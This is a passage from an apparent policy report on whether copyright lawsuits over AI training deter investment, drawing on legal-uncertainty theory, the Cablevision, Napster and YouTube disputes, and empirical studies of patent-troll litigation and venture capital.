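The part before the minus sign is the added harm that the defendant expects to escape paying for, which encourages too much activity. The second part is the higher chance of having to pay for everything, including harm that would have occurred at a reasonable level of activity, which encourages too little activity. The defendant is too bold or too cautious depending on which part is larger. Courts' mistakes don't cancel out, even if judges are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

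Both errors can arise in the example. Suppose the developer could add an archive of old magazines that would earn it $100 million and harm the magazines' owners by $50 million. Society would gain from adding it, but if the archive raised the chance of the $20 billion ruling from 20% to 21%, the developer's expected liability would rise by about $200 million, and it would leave the archive out. Now suppose the harm is $200 million and the archive doesn't change the chance of the ruling. If the developer had to pay for the added harm only when it lost, its expected liability would rise by $40 million. It would use the archive, even though the harm outweighed the benefit.

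Schwartz (1998) judged in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry, that excessive caution is the usual result unless courts vary greatly in what they require. That exception may well apply to AI training, because Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed sharply about market dilution within the same week.

Other scholars have doubted that vague rules cause excessive caution. Schwartz gave the example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. If a court wrongly requires eleven feet and the owner has built ten, the owner should be liable only for balls that the extra foot would have stopped. Under that approach a small violation leads to little liability, and uncertainty leads only to too little care. But under statutory damages, a developer ordinarily owes at least $750 for each eligible work however narrowly its fair use defence failed, so the case for expecting caution is stronger in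 copyright.

In some models, a company either obeys the law or disobeys it. Court errors in either direction weaken the reason to obey, because companies that obey sometimes lose and companies that disobey sometimes win. A developer that expects copyright owners to sue whether or not it pays for licences has less reason to pay for them. Schwartz complained that there was almost no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how people respond. The later article *Probabilistic Compliance* described the main theoretical result, that uncertainty can increase or reduce compliance, as still largely undeveloped.

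### How cautious licences narrow fair use

Caution by one company can also increase the legal risk for others, because it can make fair use law stricter without a new statute or court ruling. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, gives the example of a user who has an 80% chance of winning on fair use but buys a licence anyway, because losing would be so expensive. Others do the same, and within a few years there is an active market for such licences. Courts count the loss of an existing market against fair use, so the next user's chance of winning may be only 20%. Uses that once seemed completely safe then become doubtful, and people start buying licences for those too.

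Gibson's main example was film. One film reportedly cost $218 to make but needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it. Insurers and distributors wanted to avoid any lawsuit, even one the film-maker would have won.

In the invented example, if rivals' licences raised the chance of the ruling from 20% to 30%, investing now would be worth nothing to the developer. Each rival might still have good reason to buy a licence, because it would gain the protection while other developers bore much of the added risk.

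*Rights Accretion Redux* (Gibson, 2020) corrected two parts of the argument. First, the process doesn't depend on people disliking risk. Legal fees, the threat of an injunction and statutory damages can make a licence the cheaper choice even for someone who likes risk, and a user who wins in court shares the benefit with everyone else who can rely on the precedent. Second, Gibson had been too pessimistic about resistance. Documentary makers agreed on a code of fair use and persuaded their insurers to accept it.

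It is uncertain how well the theory fits AI. Gibson expected the effect to be weaker where copying is hard to detect, as in software. Copying is also hard to detect in AI, because outsiders can't easily see what a developer trained on. Courts also grant injunctions less readily than Gibson assumed in 2007. But rights holders are already using existing licences as evidence against OpenAI, as the theory predicts. A court that followed Judge Chhabria in treating the argument about lost licence fees as circular would remove much of the effect.

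### Four things that legal risk can chill

The claim that lawsuits chill AI can mean four different things, and any one of them can happen without the others. The table lists observations that would help distinguish them.

| What might suffer | Evidence for a chilling effect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | Companies exposed to the suits cut or postpone spending compared with similar companies that are not | Spending changes alike in both groups after important suits and rulings |
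| Who invests | Start-ups that train models lose funding or close while large developers carry on | Start-ups enter and raise money as easily in exposed fields as in others |
| Data and products | On legal advice, developers drop data they could probably use lawfully, or hold back products | Developers drop only pirated data, or drop data because of its cost or quality |
| Openness about data | Companies that used to describe their training data stop after the suits begin | Secrecy was already growing, or grows just as fast where nobody can sue |

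High total investment is weak evidence against a chilling effect, and rising company valuations are even weaker. Pindyck pointed out that more uncertainty can raise the value of a firm's opportunities while reducing what it spends on them. In the mid-1980s, when future oil prices became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for drilling rights but spent less on development. A rush of new projects soon after a favourable ruling would be better evidence that developers had been waiting.

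Legal risk could also change who invests without changing the total amount invested. If large developers hired the staff and bought the computing power that failed start-ups would have used, American AI might lose little at first. It would lose more later if one of those start-ups would have found a better method. But start-ups close for many reasons, and the cost of computing power would favour large companies even if nobody sued.

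A developer that stops downloading books from a shadow library is only doing what the law intends, so a change in the data developers use is not by itself evidence of a chilling effect. Liability can also steer research towards safer designs. In Shavell's model, a company that can pay for the harm it causes has reason to spend money on preventing it. For an AI developer, that might mean better filters against repeating copyrighted passages, or methods that need less disputed data. This prediction would be supported if companies exposed to liability spent more on such measures, and weakened if they abandoned the products concerned. The incentive is weakest for companies with few assets, which would not have to pay for most of the harm.

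Uncertain liability may make a developer less open even if it changes nothing about its training. Gibson observed that people who rely on fair use tend to keep quiet about it, while copyright owners have good reason to publicise the licences they sell. A developer that publishes a full list of its sources makes it easier for owners to find their works and sue. Keeping the list secret may do the developer little harm, but it deprives other researchers of useful information. It also makes it harder to measure how liability affects the data developers use, because a company can drop a dataset it never disclosed without outsiders noticing.

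## What copyright rulings did to investment in earlier digital technologies

If fear of a court ruling holds investors back, they should invest more once a court rules in the technology's favour. Something like this seems to have happened after an American appeals court changed the law on recording television in August 2008. Two economists estimated that the ruling brought US cloud computing start-ups between $728 million and $1.3 billion in extra venture capital over the next two and a half years. The other evidence from earlier copyright disputes is less precise. It is mostly what founders and investors said about lawsuits, and how products fared while their makers were in court.

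### The *Cablevision* ruling

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store programmes on the company's computers rather than in the customer's home. Customers would press "record" on an ordinary remote control, and Cablevision would play the programme back to them later. Television networks and film studios sued that May, arguing that Cablevision, not the customer, was making the copies, which would have made the company liable for every programme anyone recorded.

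A trial judge agreed with the copyright holders in March 2007. In August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision*, holding that Cablevision's system infringed neither the right to copy the programmes nor the right to perform them publicly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2009.

The ruling mattered to any company that kept customers' files on its own computers, a business now known as cloud computing. If customers stored songs and films they had bought, the company could face the same claim as Cablevision. The decision bound trial judges only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but other courts pay close attention to the Second Circuit on copyright, and it was the first appeals court to decide the question. The decision was a surprise because the court had a reputation for favouring copyright owners. Any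 appeal from Judge Stein's ruling on OpenAI will go to the same court.

### How Lerner and Rafert estimated the effect

In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), Lerner and Rafert treated the ruling as a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. Lerner, a Harvard economist, had circulated a first version in 2011. The two searched a database of venture deals for companies whose descriptions included the word "cloud" and added others from published lists of cloud businesses. Removing companies that did not fit or had no investment figures left 243 companies.

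To separate the effect of the August 2008 ruling from everything else happening to cloud computing, Lerner and Rafert used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, in this case cloud companies in the European Union. For most of their tests they measured cloud computing's share of all venture capital going to information technology, because the total swings widely. The figures below compare the ten quarters up to June 2008 with the ten quarters that followed.

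| Quarterly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud investment | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
| EU cloud investment | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |
| US cloud share of technology venture capital | 3.18% | 6.34% | +3.16 points |
| EU cloud share of technology venture capital | 1.17% | 1.76% | +0.59 points |
| US cloud financing rounds | 16.7 | 24.0 | +44% |
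| EU cloud financing rounds | 1.2 | 2.0 | +67% |

Their basic equation was:

Share = β₀ + β₁(US) + β₂(After) + β₃(US × After) + other factors + error

"US" equals one for American companies and zero for European ones, and "After" equals one from the third quarter of 2008. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more the American share rose than the European share. Without adjusting for other factors, the difference is 3.16 − 0.59 = 2.57 percentage points. American technology companies were raising roughly $2.8 billion of venture capital a quarter after the ruling, and 2.57% of that is about $73 million a quarter, or $730 million over the whole period.

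Allowing for economic growth and the spread of broadband changed the estimate only slightly, to $728 million. Comparing medians instead of averages, which gives less weight to unusual quarters, produced $904 million to $952 million. The top of the published range, about $1.3 billion, comes from measuring investment in dollars instead of shares.

Lerner and Rafert also looked at share prices. On the day of the appeals ruling and the day after, 25 listed companies with cloud businesses returned 1.2% to 1.4% more than market movements predicted. Eighteen of them did better than predicted and seven did worse. Their shares had fallen about half a percent after the trial ruling of March 2007, which surprised few people.

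### How much of the estimate survives scrutiny

The European comparison group is very small. Its companies raised $88.7 million in the ten quarters after the ruling, $34 million of it in a single quarter. Before the ruling they completed little more than one financing round a quarter, so one or two extra deals could have changed the result noticeably.

The estimated effect of $728 million is also larger than the entire recorded increase in investment. American cloud companies raised $1.31 billion in the ten quarters before the ruling and $1.85 billion in the ten after it, a rise of $537 million. The effect could still be that large if investment would otherwise have fallen, as the method assumes. Total venture capital for technology shrank after 2008, so if cloud computing's share of it in the United States had risen by only 0.59 points, as it did in Europe, investment would have dropped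 from about $131 million a quarter to about $112 million.

But a rise of 0.59 points increased the European share by half, and would have increased the American share by less than a fifth. If the American share would have grown by half without the ruling, the ruling's estimated effect falls to about $440 million. Comparing growth in dollars gives an even smaller estimate. If American investment had grown by 27% without the ruling, as European investment did, it would have reached $166 million a quarter, leaving only about $185 million over ten quarters for the ruling to explain. The number of financing rounds grew faster for European cloud companies than for American ones. Lerner and Rafert reported that their results also held with logarithms, which compare proportional growth, but they did not publish those figures, and logarithms cannot be calculated for quarters with no investment.

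The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling. The equation adjusts for falling economic output, but the recession could have helped cloud companies in ways that this adjustment misses. A start-up short of cash in 2009 had good reason to rent computing power rather than buy servers, and American investors, who were closest to Amazon and Google, may have seen the opportunity first. American companies may also have started using the word "cloud" sooner, which would have made them more likely to be included in the sample.

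Lerner and Rafert partly answered this by showing that American cloud investment had not been pulling ahead of European investment before the ruling, and had not jumped when Amazon and Google launched their main cloud services in 2006. But it did not jump immediately after the ruling either, which they attributed to the six to twelve months it usually takes to raise venture capital. That explanation is reasonable, but a delayed effect is much harder to separate from other changes in 2009 and 2010, including the launch of Microsoft's cloud platform.

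Some of their later tests are weaker than they look. They expected companies that rent out storage to gain most, since customers might store copyrighted files there, and companies that sell ready-made software to gain little. Relative to Europe, the share of investment going to storage companies rose by 1.17 points, which was statistically significant, and the share going to software companies rose by 0.89 points, which was not. The difference between the two increases is far smaller than the margin of error, so the test does not establish that the more exposed companies gained more.

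They also repeated the analysis for internet companies in general, where they expected no effect. The American share fell by about eight points relative to the European one, which rules out a general American boom in internet investment as the explanation. It also means that the two shares could move several points apart for reasons unrelated to *Cablevision*, although the fall was proportionally smaller because the internet group was much larger to begin with.

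A comparison within the United States is more persuasive because it does not rely on Europe. In New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the three states where the ruling was binding, the odds that a venture deal involved a cloud company doubled relative to the rest of the country after the decision. Most of the change presumably came from New York, though, where the technology industry was also growing for other reasons.

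The statistical confidence also varies with the method. The main result is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. When Lerner and Rafert allowed for shocks shared by observations from the same quarter, the result was significant only at the 10% level. A separate test of 5,539 individual deals appears far more certain, but its margins of error are unreliable because they are based on only two regions.

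The recession is less likely to explain the share prices, since investors reacted within two days. But all 25 returns cover the same two days, so any other good news for technology companies would have raised them all. Several of the companies, such as Amazon, also earned most of their revenue elsewhere.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies that benefited from the ruling, partly funded the research. That is a reason to look closely at choices that raised the estimate, such as comparing percentage points instead of growth rates. The ruling probably did increase investment in American cloud companies, since the share prices and the New York figures both suggest this independently of the European data, but an effect of a few hundred million dollars is as easy to defend as one of $728 million.

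### What followed the French and German rulings

Lerner and Rafert also tested the effect of court rulings against online video recorders. Wizzgo, a French company, launched one in May 2008. By November a Paris court had banned it from copying the main channels' programmes and ordered it to pay more than €440,000, and similar French services closed. In Germany, trial courts ruled against two such services in 2006 and 2007, and later rulings left their legal status unclear.

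Lerner and Rafert estimated that cloud investment afterwards fell by about $2 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million in Germany, relative to the rest of the EU. Investment grew more elsewhere in the EU, but recorded investment did not fall in either country. French cloud companies raised no venture capital in the three years before the Wizzgo ruling and $3.6 million in the two years after it. German cloud companies raised none before the first ruling or for more than two years after it, and then raised $5.5 million in a single quarter.

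One version of the French analysis, calculated in dollars, put the loss at $9.9 million a quarter. That is slightly more than the average quarterly investment in cloud companies in the entire EU at the time. We cannot tell from numbers this small whether the rulings drove investors away.

### Music start-ups after Napster

In July 2000 a judge ordered the music-swapping service Napster to stop, the first injunction a US court had granted against a service of its kind. *Copyright and innovation* (Carrier, 2012) uses that order as a case study. In 2011 and 2012 Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. They included a former chief executive of Napster and Hilary Rosen, who had led the record labels' trade association, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music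 Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*.

Carrier concluded that the injunction reduced innovation and turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland". Interviewees described start-ups that designed their services to comply with the *Napster* ruling and still ended up in court. One company with several million users offered to pay the labels whatever they asked, but the labels demanded that it close. A senior label official admitted demanding such large advance payments that start-ups went bankrupt.

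Much of the deterrent effect came from the threat of damages. One interviewee called statutory damages "effectively infinite". Another said the labels told him that they would sue him personally and that his defence would cost $15 million to $20 million. The founders in these accounts therefore feared losing their savings as well as their companies, even when they thought they had followed the law.

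The quotations themselves are probably accurate. *Copyright and Innovation* (Carrier, 2013), a reply to critics, reports that Carrier sent every interviewee the quotations he planned to use. Twenty-eight interviewees confirmed or slightly corrected theirs, and the law review checked those from the other three against recordings. But accurate quotations can still give a misleading account of causes. The interviewees were looking back about ten years, and founders whose companies had failed had a reason to blame the labels. The sample leaves out people who dropped plans for a music start-up before founding one, which could bias it the other way.

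A more serious problem is that technology stocks began to crash in March 2000, four months before the injunction. Venture investment across all industries then fell by almost 90% in two years, as Lerner and Rafert noted when explaining why they used shares of investment. Money for music start-ups would have become scarce even if Napster had won. Without a comparison group, interviews can't show how much scarcer the ruling made it.

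Replying for the Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade group, Marks reported in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that the share of venture capital going to media and entertainment rose from 4.6% before the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, another file-sharing service, to 7.1% afterwards. Venture capitalists had warned of disaster before the ruling. Music companies raised more than $1 billion in 2011 and 2012, and Marks counted more than 500 digital music services, ten times as many as a decade earlier.

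Carrier replied that the media and entertainment category also includes televisions, games and sports facilities, and that investment in 2011 and 2012 came after the "lost decade" he had described. Both objections are fair, but the figures still make it hard to believe that the damage was permanent. Neither side produced investment figures for digital music alone that went back to before the injunction.

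They also disagreed about what would have happened if Napster had won. Carrier's interviewees, including some from the labels, thought the labels would have had to negotiate with it. Marks asked why Napster would have paid for licences after a court had ruled that it didn't need them. Publishers would face the same question about AI companies if the courts decided that AI training needs no licence.

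Picker (2013), in *Copyright and Technology*, accepted that copyright affects innovation but complained that the interviews revealed little about which rules matter. Carrier did name two rules he would change first, statutory damages and personal liability, because together they let a plaintiff threaten a start-up with ruin whatever the merits of the case.

### The suits against Napster's investors

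The labels and music publishers also pursued Napster's financial backers. The two largest were Hummer Winblad, a San Francisco venture capital firm that invested $13 million, and Bertelsmann, a German media company that lent Napster $85 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster’s Saga Back in Court*. Both knew about the legal risk and funded Napster anyway. Hummer Winblad invested after the labels sued but before any ruling, as The Register's *Music Pigopolists aim snouts at finance capital* (2003) pointed out, and Bertelsmann made its loan after the judge granted the injunction.

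After Napster went bankrupt, the labels and publishers sued both investors in 2003, arguing that the two had controlled Napster and were therefore liable for its infringement. The publishers' claim alone was for $17 billion, according to Pinsent Masons' *Bertelsmann settles a legacy Napster claim*. In July 2004 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the claims. Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004) that plaintiffs might now directly sue venture capital firms and even individual partners.

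The case never reached a final judgment. Hummer Winblad had a tentative settlement with Universal and EMI by December 2006 (Urda, *End In Sight For Hummer Winblad In Napster Saga*, 2006). Bertelsmann paid Universal $61 million and Warner $110 million (BetaNews, *Warner, Bertelsmann Settle Over Napster*, 2007). It also settled with EMI for an undisclosed sum; *The End is Near* (Ottaviani, 2007) relayed a figure of between $50 million and $150 million. *Bertelsmann Agrees To Pay One More Time* (Techdirt, 2007) put the total at about $300 million, three and a half times what Bertelsmann had lent.

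These payments undermined the limit on losses that normally protects shareholders. Investors have much more reason to avoid a company if they may have to pay its damages themselves. Venture capitalists told Lerner and Rafert that the Napster suits had made them more worried about cloud start-ups.

A later case reassured investors somewhat. Universal sued the video website Veoh in September 2007 and added three of Veoh's investors as defendants the following August. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims against the investors in February 2009. Napster's investors had faced a real legal risk, but not every backer of a company accused of infringement did, and an investor could reduce the risk by staying out of management.

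### What investors told Booz & Company

Surveying investors is another way to measure fear of liability. For *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment* (2011), Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues at the consulting firm Booz & Company surveyed 189 angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into very young companies, and interviewed 24 venture capitalists. They asked the angels how willing they would be, under different laws, to invest in an imaginary company that hosted or distributed digital content.

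| Legal rule | Share of angels interested |
|---|---|
| The law as it stood | 27% |
| Courts hold websites liable for what users upload | 5% |
| Plaintiffs can sue users more easily | 14% |
| Licences are cheaper and simpler to get | 50% |
| Websites can resolve disputes quickly | 57% |
| The law limits penalties for websites that act in good faith | 58% |

Of the investors surveyed, 89% were also uncomfortable investing where damages were uncertain and potentially large, and 81% would rather invest in a weak economy under existing law than in a strong one where websites were liable. These answers support the argument that uncertainty itself deters investors, and suggest that clear limits on damages or easier licensing could attract investment without making copying free.

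However, the angels were judging an imaginary company with no money at stake, and some of their answers are hard to take literally. Their choices implied that if websites were liable, they would need an extra return of 20 times their investment to be as willing to invest, when their usual return was about three times. An investor who expected to earn 15 times the original stake would be unlikely to refuse because of a copyright rule. The 81% fall in interest, from 27% to 5%, is also a fall in the share of angels who would consider the company, not in the amount they would invest.

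Google paid for the survey while Viacom, the owner of MTV, was suing Google's subsidiary YouTube over uploaded videos. Le Merle had once been president of Keiretsu Forum, the angel investor network that provided respondents and advised on the questions. Opponents of two antipiracy bills then included the survey in a campaign packet, Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*. Fifth Era's *The Impact of Internet Regulation on Early Stage Investment* (2014), a similar survey of 330 investors in eight countries, found that 89% thought the legal environment had at least a modest negative effect on their investing. It shares the earlier survey's weakness of recording what investors said rather than what they did.

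### Products that grew while courts decided

Three of the most famous copyright defendants expanded while their cases were in court. One was Sony, which Universal and Disney sued over its Betamax video recorder in 1976, when few American homes had a video recorder. JVC's rival VHS format reached the United States the next year despite the suit, and other manufacturers adopted it. Americans bought about 800,000 video recorders in 1980. An appeals court ruled in October 1981 that Sony was liable, but sales kept rising, to about two million in 1982 and four million in 1983. Sony won in the Supreme Court in January 1984.

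The appeals ruling might have done more harm if the Supreme Court had let it stand. On Jotwell, a website for legal scholarship, a review of Carrier's article argued that the Supreme Court's decision for Sony protected many later copying technologies, few of which would otherwise have reached the market. Sales during the case cannot test that claim, because they show only that Sony and its competitors were willing to sell while they waited for the final ruling.

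Google began scanning library books in 2004. In August 2005 it paused its scanning of copyrighted books to let publishers object, and that autumn authors and publishers filed separate suits against it. Google resumed scanning those books in November, with both suits pending. By the time a judge ruled in its favor in 2013, it had scanned more than 20 million books.

The suit may still have affected what Google did with the scans. For most copyrighted books, readers could see only short extracts. A proposed settlement would have let Google sell access to millions of out-of-print titles, but the judge rejected it in 2011, so that service never opened. Microsoft scanned copyrighted books only with permission. It had scanned about 750,000 books when it closed its project in 2008, though it gave commercial reasons for the closure.

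YouTube users were uploading about six hours of video a minute in mid-2007, a few months after Viacom sued the company for more than $1 billion. By 2013 they were uploading 100 hours a minute. The companies settled in 2014. YouTube also built a filter that compares uploads with copyrighted videos. It reportedly cost $30 million and took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to Le Merle and colleagues. The filter later let rights holders choose between blocking a copy and taking the advertising revenue from it. Legal pressure may well have encouraged this useful invention, although YouTube was already working on the filter when Viacom sued.

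Veoh is a good comparison to YouTube because it was also a video website, a large media company sued it in the same year, and it also won in the trial court. It went bankrupt in February 2010, five months after its victory. Google owned YouTube and could pay its lawyers indefinitely, while Veoh depended on venture capital. Veoh was also losing the competition for viewers, so the suit was probably not the only cause. Measuring only the total amount of video online would miss the loss of a competitor.

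### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

In the *Cablevision*, *Napster* and *Sony* disputes, as in the cases over AI training, many companies were waiting for an answer to much the same legal question, so a decision about one of them could change the prospects of all. If the Second Circuit rules on training in the OpenAI case, investors everywhere will probably react, even though the decision will bind judges in only three states. The answer may not last, either. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, set up in New York to take advantage of the *Cablevision* ruling, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014.

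Far more money is going into AI than went into these earlier technologies. The American cloud companies in Lerner and Rafert's sample together raised $1.85 billion in ten quarters, less than 3% of Meta's capital spending in 2025 alone. Venture capitalists supplied most of the money for Veoh and the music start-ups and could withhold it after a single bad ruling. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their own profits, so their position is more like Google's during the book-scanning case. Start-ups that train their own models are closer to Veoh or ROSS.

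AI developers also have less legal protection than cloud companies and video websites in one respect. Those companies mostly faced claims over files that their customers stored or shared, and a 1998 law protected websites that removed infringing material when asked. AI developers choose and copy their training data themselves, so that law doesn't protect them and they depend on fair use instead.

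AI developers, however, are dealing with rights holders who are more willing to sell than the record labels were. Carrier's interviewees said labels refused to license almost any independent service, and the venture capitalists in Lerner and Rafert's study said the cost of negotiating licences for cloud start-ups was prohibitive. An AI developer that lost in court could at least buy some of the material it needed, an option several of the music start-ups asked for and never got.

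## What patent suits and product liability did to research and investment

Economists have studied how lawsuits affect innovation much more closely in patent and product liability law than in copyright. Both fields have thousands of recorded suits and several legal changes that affected some companies far more than others. The best studies find that legal risk can reduce research, halt product releases and deter investors. But many of the effects are modest, and moderate liability is sometimes associated with more research.

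One difference between patents and copyright matters when applying any of the patent studies to training data. A company can infringe a patent it has never heard of, because a patent covers an invention even if someone else later comes up with it independently. Copyright forbids only copying, so an AI developer can often find out in advance whose works it is using, while a software company may learn of a patent only when the owner demands money.

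Many such demands come from patent assertion entities, often called patent trolls, which make money by enforcing patents and do not make products. A manufacturer that sues a rival risks a countersuit over its own products and may have to hand over many documents. A patent assertion entity has few documents and no products that a defendant could countersue over, so a long case costs it much less than it costs the defendant.

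### Research spending by companies that lost or settled

*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) examines suits that these firms and some individual inventors brought against listed companies between 2005 and 2015. In an average year, a listed company had about a 9% chance of facing one. Holding one standard deviation more cash than average roughly doubled that chance. Cash from divisions unrelated to the alleged infringement attracted suits almost as strongly as cash from the accused division. Cash had no such effect on patent suits by manufacturers, or on disputes over contracts, labour or the environment.

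To measure how losing affected research, the study compared 1,929 instances in which a company lost or settled with 533 in which it won or the case was dismissed. Research spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before the suits. In the two years after filing, annual research spending at the companies that lost or settled fell by about $164 million relative to the others. In a separate regression, their later research spending was lower by 1.73% of assets, about a fifth of the 8.7% average.

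The one-fifth estimate is less certain than it looks. The regression compares the two groups' spending after the suits, and its listed controls do not include each company's earlier spending. Some dismissals may also have followed private settlements, which would make the comparison less reliable. Cohen and colleagues warned that an unobserved difference, such as a lack of serious research at some companies, could explain both why those companies lost and why they later spent less.

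They found no fall in research at companies that lost to or settled with another manufacturer, and concluded that the harm was specific to patent assertion entities. This matters for AI because the publishers and record labels suing developers sell their own products. But the comparison included only 38 cases in which the defendant won or got a dismissal. The estimate was a rise of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so a fall as large as the one that followed suits by patent assertion entities is also consistent with the data.

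The two kinds of settlement also pay different people. Cohen and colleagues cited an estimate that inventors receive only about five cents of each dollar that companies pay to patent assertion entities. The *Bartz* settlement pays authors and publishers, so money from an AI developer's research budget is at least more likely to reach the people whose work the developer used.

### Product releases while a suit is pending

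A lawsuit over hospital software suggests one reason defendants innovate less. In November 2005 Acacia, a large patent assertion entity, announced that it had bought two patents on storing and transmitting medical images. Nearly two years later its subsidiary sued GE, Fujifilm, Siemens, Philips and McKesson in the Eastern District of Texas, a court with a reputation for favouring patent owners. The subsidiary asked for an injunction and triple damages.

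Most of these companies also sold hospitals software that handled only text, such as doctors' notes, which the patents did not cover. *Patent Trolls and Technology Diffusion* (Tucker, 2011) therefore compares the two kinds of product from the same seller, using purchase records from 4,829 hospitals for 2005 to 2008. After the suit, sales of imaging software fell by about a third relative to text software. Sales did not fall significantly for companies that Acacia had not yet sued. Hospitals were also asking for more bids on imaging software, so demand had not disappeared.

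The defendants released no new versions of their imaging software while the suit was pending. Tucker's explanation is that courts can triple the damages for wilful infringement, and a company that has received a complaint can no longer plead ignorance of the patent. People involved in patent disputes told Tucker that lawyers advise their clients to stop releasing new products. All five companies eventually took licences, and no jury heard the case.

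The main results rest on only four companies, because Fujifilm made no text software for comparison. Tucker's statistical tests treat the hospitals, and in one version the types of software, as the independent units, so they do little to rule out that something else happened to those four companies at the same time. The analysis also counts all of 2007 as after the suit, although Acacia did not file until September. IPWatchdog's *How misleading scholarship contorts patent enforcement into a Patent Troll fable* (2015) accused Tucker of supplying a plausible story to fit a fable, and noted that a White House report had relied on the paper.

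Still, Tucker's study suggests that large companies can become cautious too. GE and Siemens could easily afford lawyers and damages, yet they stopped updating the disputed product. Copyright law creates a similar incentive, since it also punishes wilful infringement more heavily. But imaging software was a small part of what GE and Siemens sold, so they could pause updates at little cost. A frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, would put most of its business at risk by following the same legal advice. OpenAI kept releasing new models, including GPT-5, while the New York Times was suing it.

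### Venture capital and the tipping point

Patent suits could also reduce the money available to start-ups, which have to disclose any pending litigation when they ask for venture capital. Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015), in *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity*, compared litigation with venture capital across American court districts and industries from 1995 to 2012. Their basic equation, for each district, industry and year, was:

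Venture capital = β₁(patents litigated) + β₂(patents litigated)² + other factors

They found that β₁ was positive and β₂ negative, so investment follows an upside-down U, rising with litigation up to a tipping point and then falling. The tipping point is −β₁ ÷ (2β₂), and their published coefficients give the following values.

| Patents counted | β₁ | β₂ | Tipping point, in patents litigated a year |
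|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.842 | −0.00508 | 280 |
| Software | 9.207 | −0.0397 | 116 |
| All except software | 1.089 | −0.00290 | 188 |

The lower tipping point for software fits the common complaint that software patents have such vague boundaries that companies infringe them by accident. In fields such as pharmaceuticals, where a patent often covers a single molecule, the researchers found almost no relationship.

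The curve probably rises because a growing industry has more patents worth fighting over and more companies worth funding, as Kiebzak and colleagues acknowledged, rather than because lawsuits attract investors. The falling part depends on a handful of unusual places and years. Owners litigated an average of 2.4 patents per district and industry in a year, and the tipping point of 280 is about 19 standard deviations above that. Leaving out East Texas and Delaware, where courts hear far more patent cases than local industry would explain, did not change the general pattern. But the researchers estimated that ordinary litigation beyond the tipping point led to a loss of only $109 million over five years.

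Their headline figure is 200 times larger and concerns plaintiffs who had filed at least 20 patent suits, a rough proxy for patent assertion entities. They estimated that without those plaintiffs' suits, start-ups would have raised $21.8 billion more in venture capital over five years, on top of the $131 billion they did raise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, is $8.1 billion to $41.8 billion. Each patent that such a plaintiff asserted was associated with about $1.9 million less investment according to the paper's table, but $2.7 million according to its text.

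The large estimate also depends on how many suits make a plaintiff a frequent litigator. With a threshold of 25 suits instead of 20, the result was no longer statistically significant. IPWatchdog (2014) objected to an earlier version on similar grounds, since a plaintiff could qualify by asserting patents a little more than 20 times in 17 years. The trade group that partly funded the *Cablevision* study also funded this one, and Rafert co-wrote both.

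If the curve has any counterpart in AI, it applies to start-ups that still need outside money. The curve cannot show how many copyright suits would be too many, because a count of patents gives every dispute the same weight, whereas one class action over shadow libraries cost Anthropic more than hundreds of ordinary suits would have.

### Start-ups after states passed anti-troll laws

State laws against abusive patent demands provided a better test of whether legal threats hold back small companies. Thirty-two states passed such laws at different times, so researchers could compare start-ups in states that had passed one with start-ups in states that had not yet done so. *Patent trolls and startup employment* (Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi, 2019) found that the laws raised employment at high-tech start-ups by 4.4%. The increase came from information technology companies, which patent assertion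 entities often target. One of the main reasons was better access to venture capital and to loans secured on patents.

An earlier draft by Appel and colleagues used a different group of companies and found a smaller rise, of 1.8%, at small high-tech firms. The laws had no significant effect on larger firms, and fewer businesses went bankrupt after states passed them. These results are the clearest evidence in the patent literature that the threat of suits hurts small companies most, and that a legislature can undo some of the damage. But states may have passed the laws when their technology companies were already growing and lobbying hard, a problem that the different adoption dates reduce but do not remove.

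Other effects of the same laws are harder to interpret. Dayani (2023), in *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions*, found that acquisitions of small firms declined after states adopted the laws. One possible reason is that fewer founders needed a large owner to protect them. If so, patent threats had been helping big companies buy small ones, which would support the Justice Department's worry about concentration more than its worry about foreign adversaries. *Legal Shields, Hidden Costs*, a more recent study of information technology firms, indicates that the laws can also raise costs for companies that want to enforce their own patents.

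The state laws regulated letters demanding money, many of which rested on weak claims. The main copyright suits against AI companies are much stronger. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion after a judge ruled against it on piracy, and ROSS lost on appeal. A law against abusive demands would not affect such claims. To give AI start-ups comparable relief, Congress would have to limit valid claims too, for example by capping statutory damages, and rights holders would bear part of the cost.

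### Research after injunctions became harder to get

Before the *eBay* ruling of 2006, courts granted injunctions almost automatically in patent cases, so a patent on a tiny part of a product could shut down the whole product. That threat largely explains why BlackBerry's maker paid NTP so much to settle two months before the ruling. One patent litigator said at the time that the settlement would have been a tenth as large if the company had known it could avoid an injunction and face only damages.

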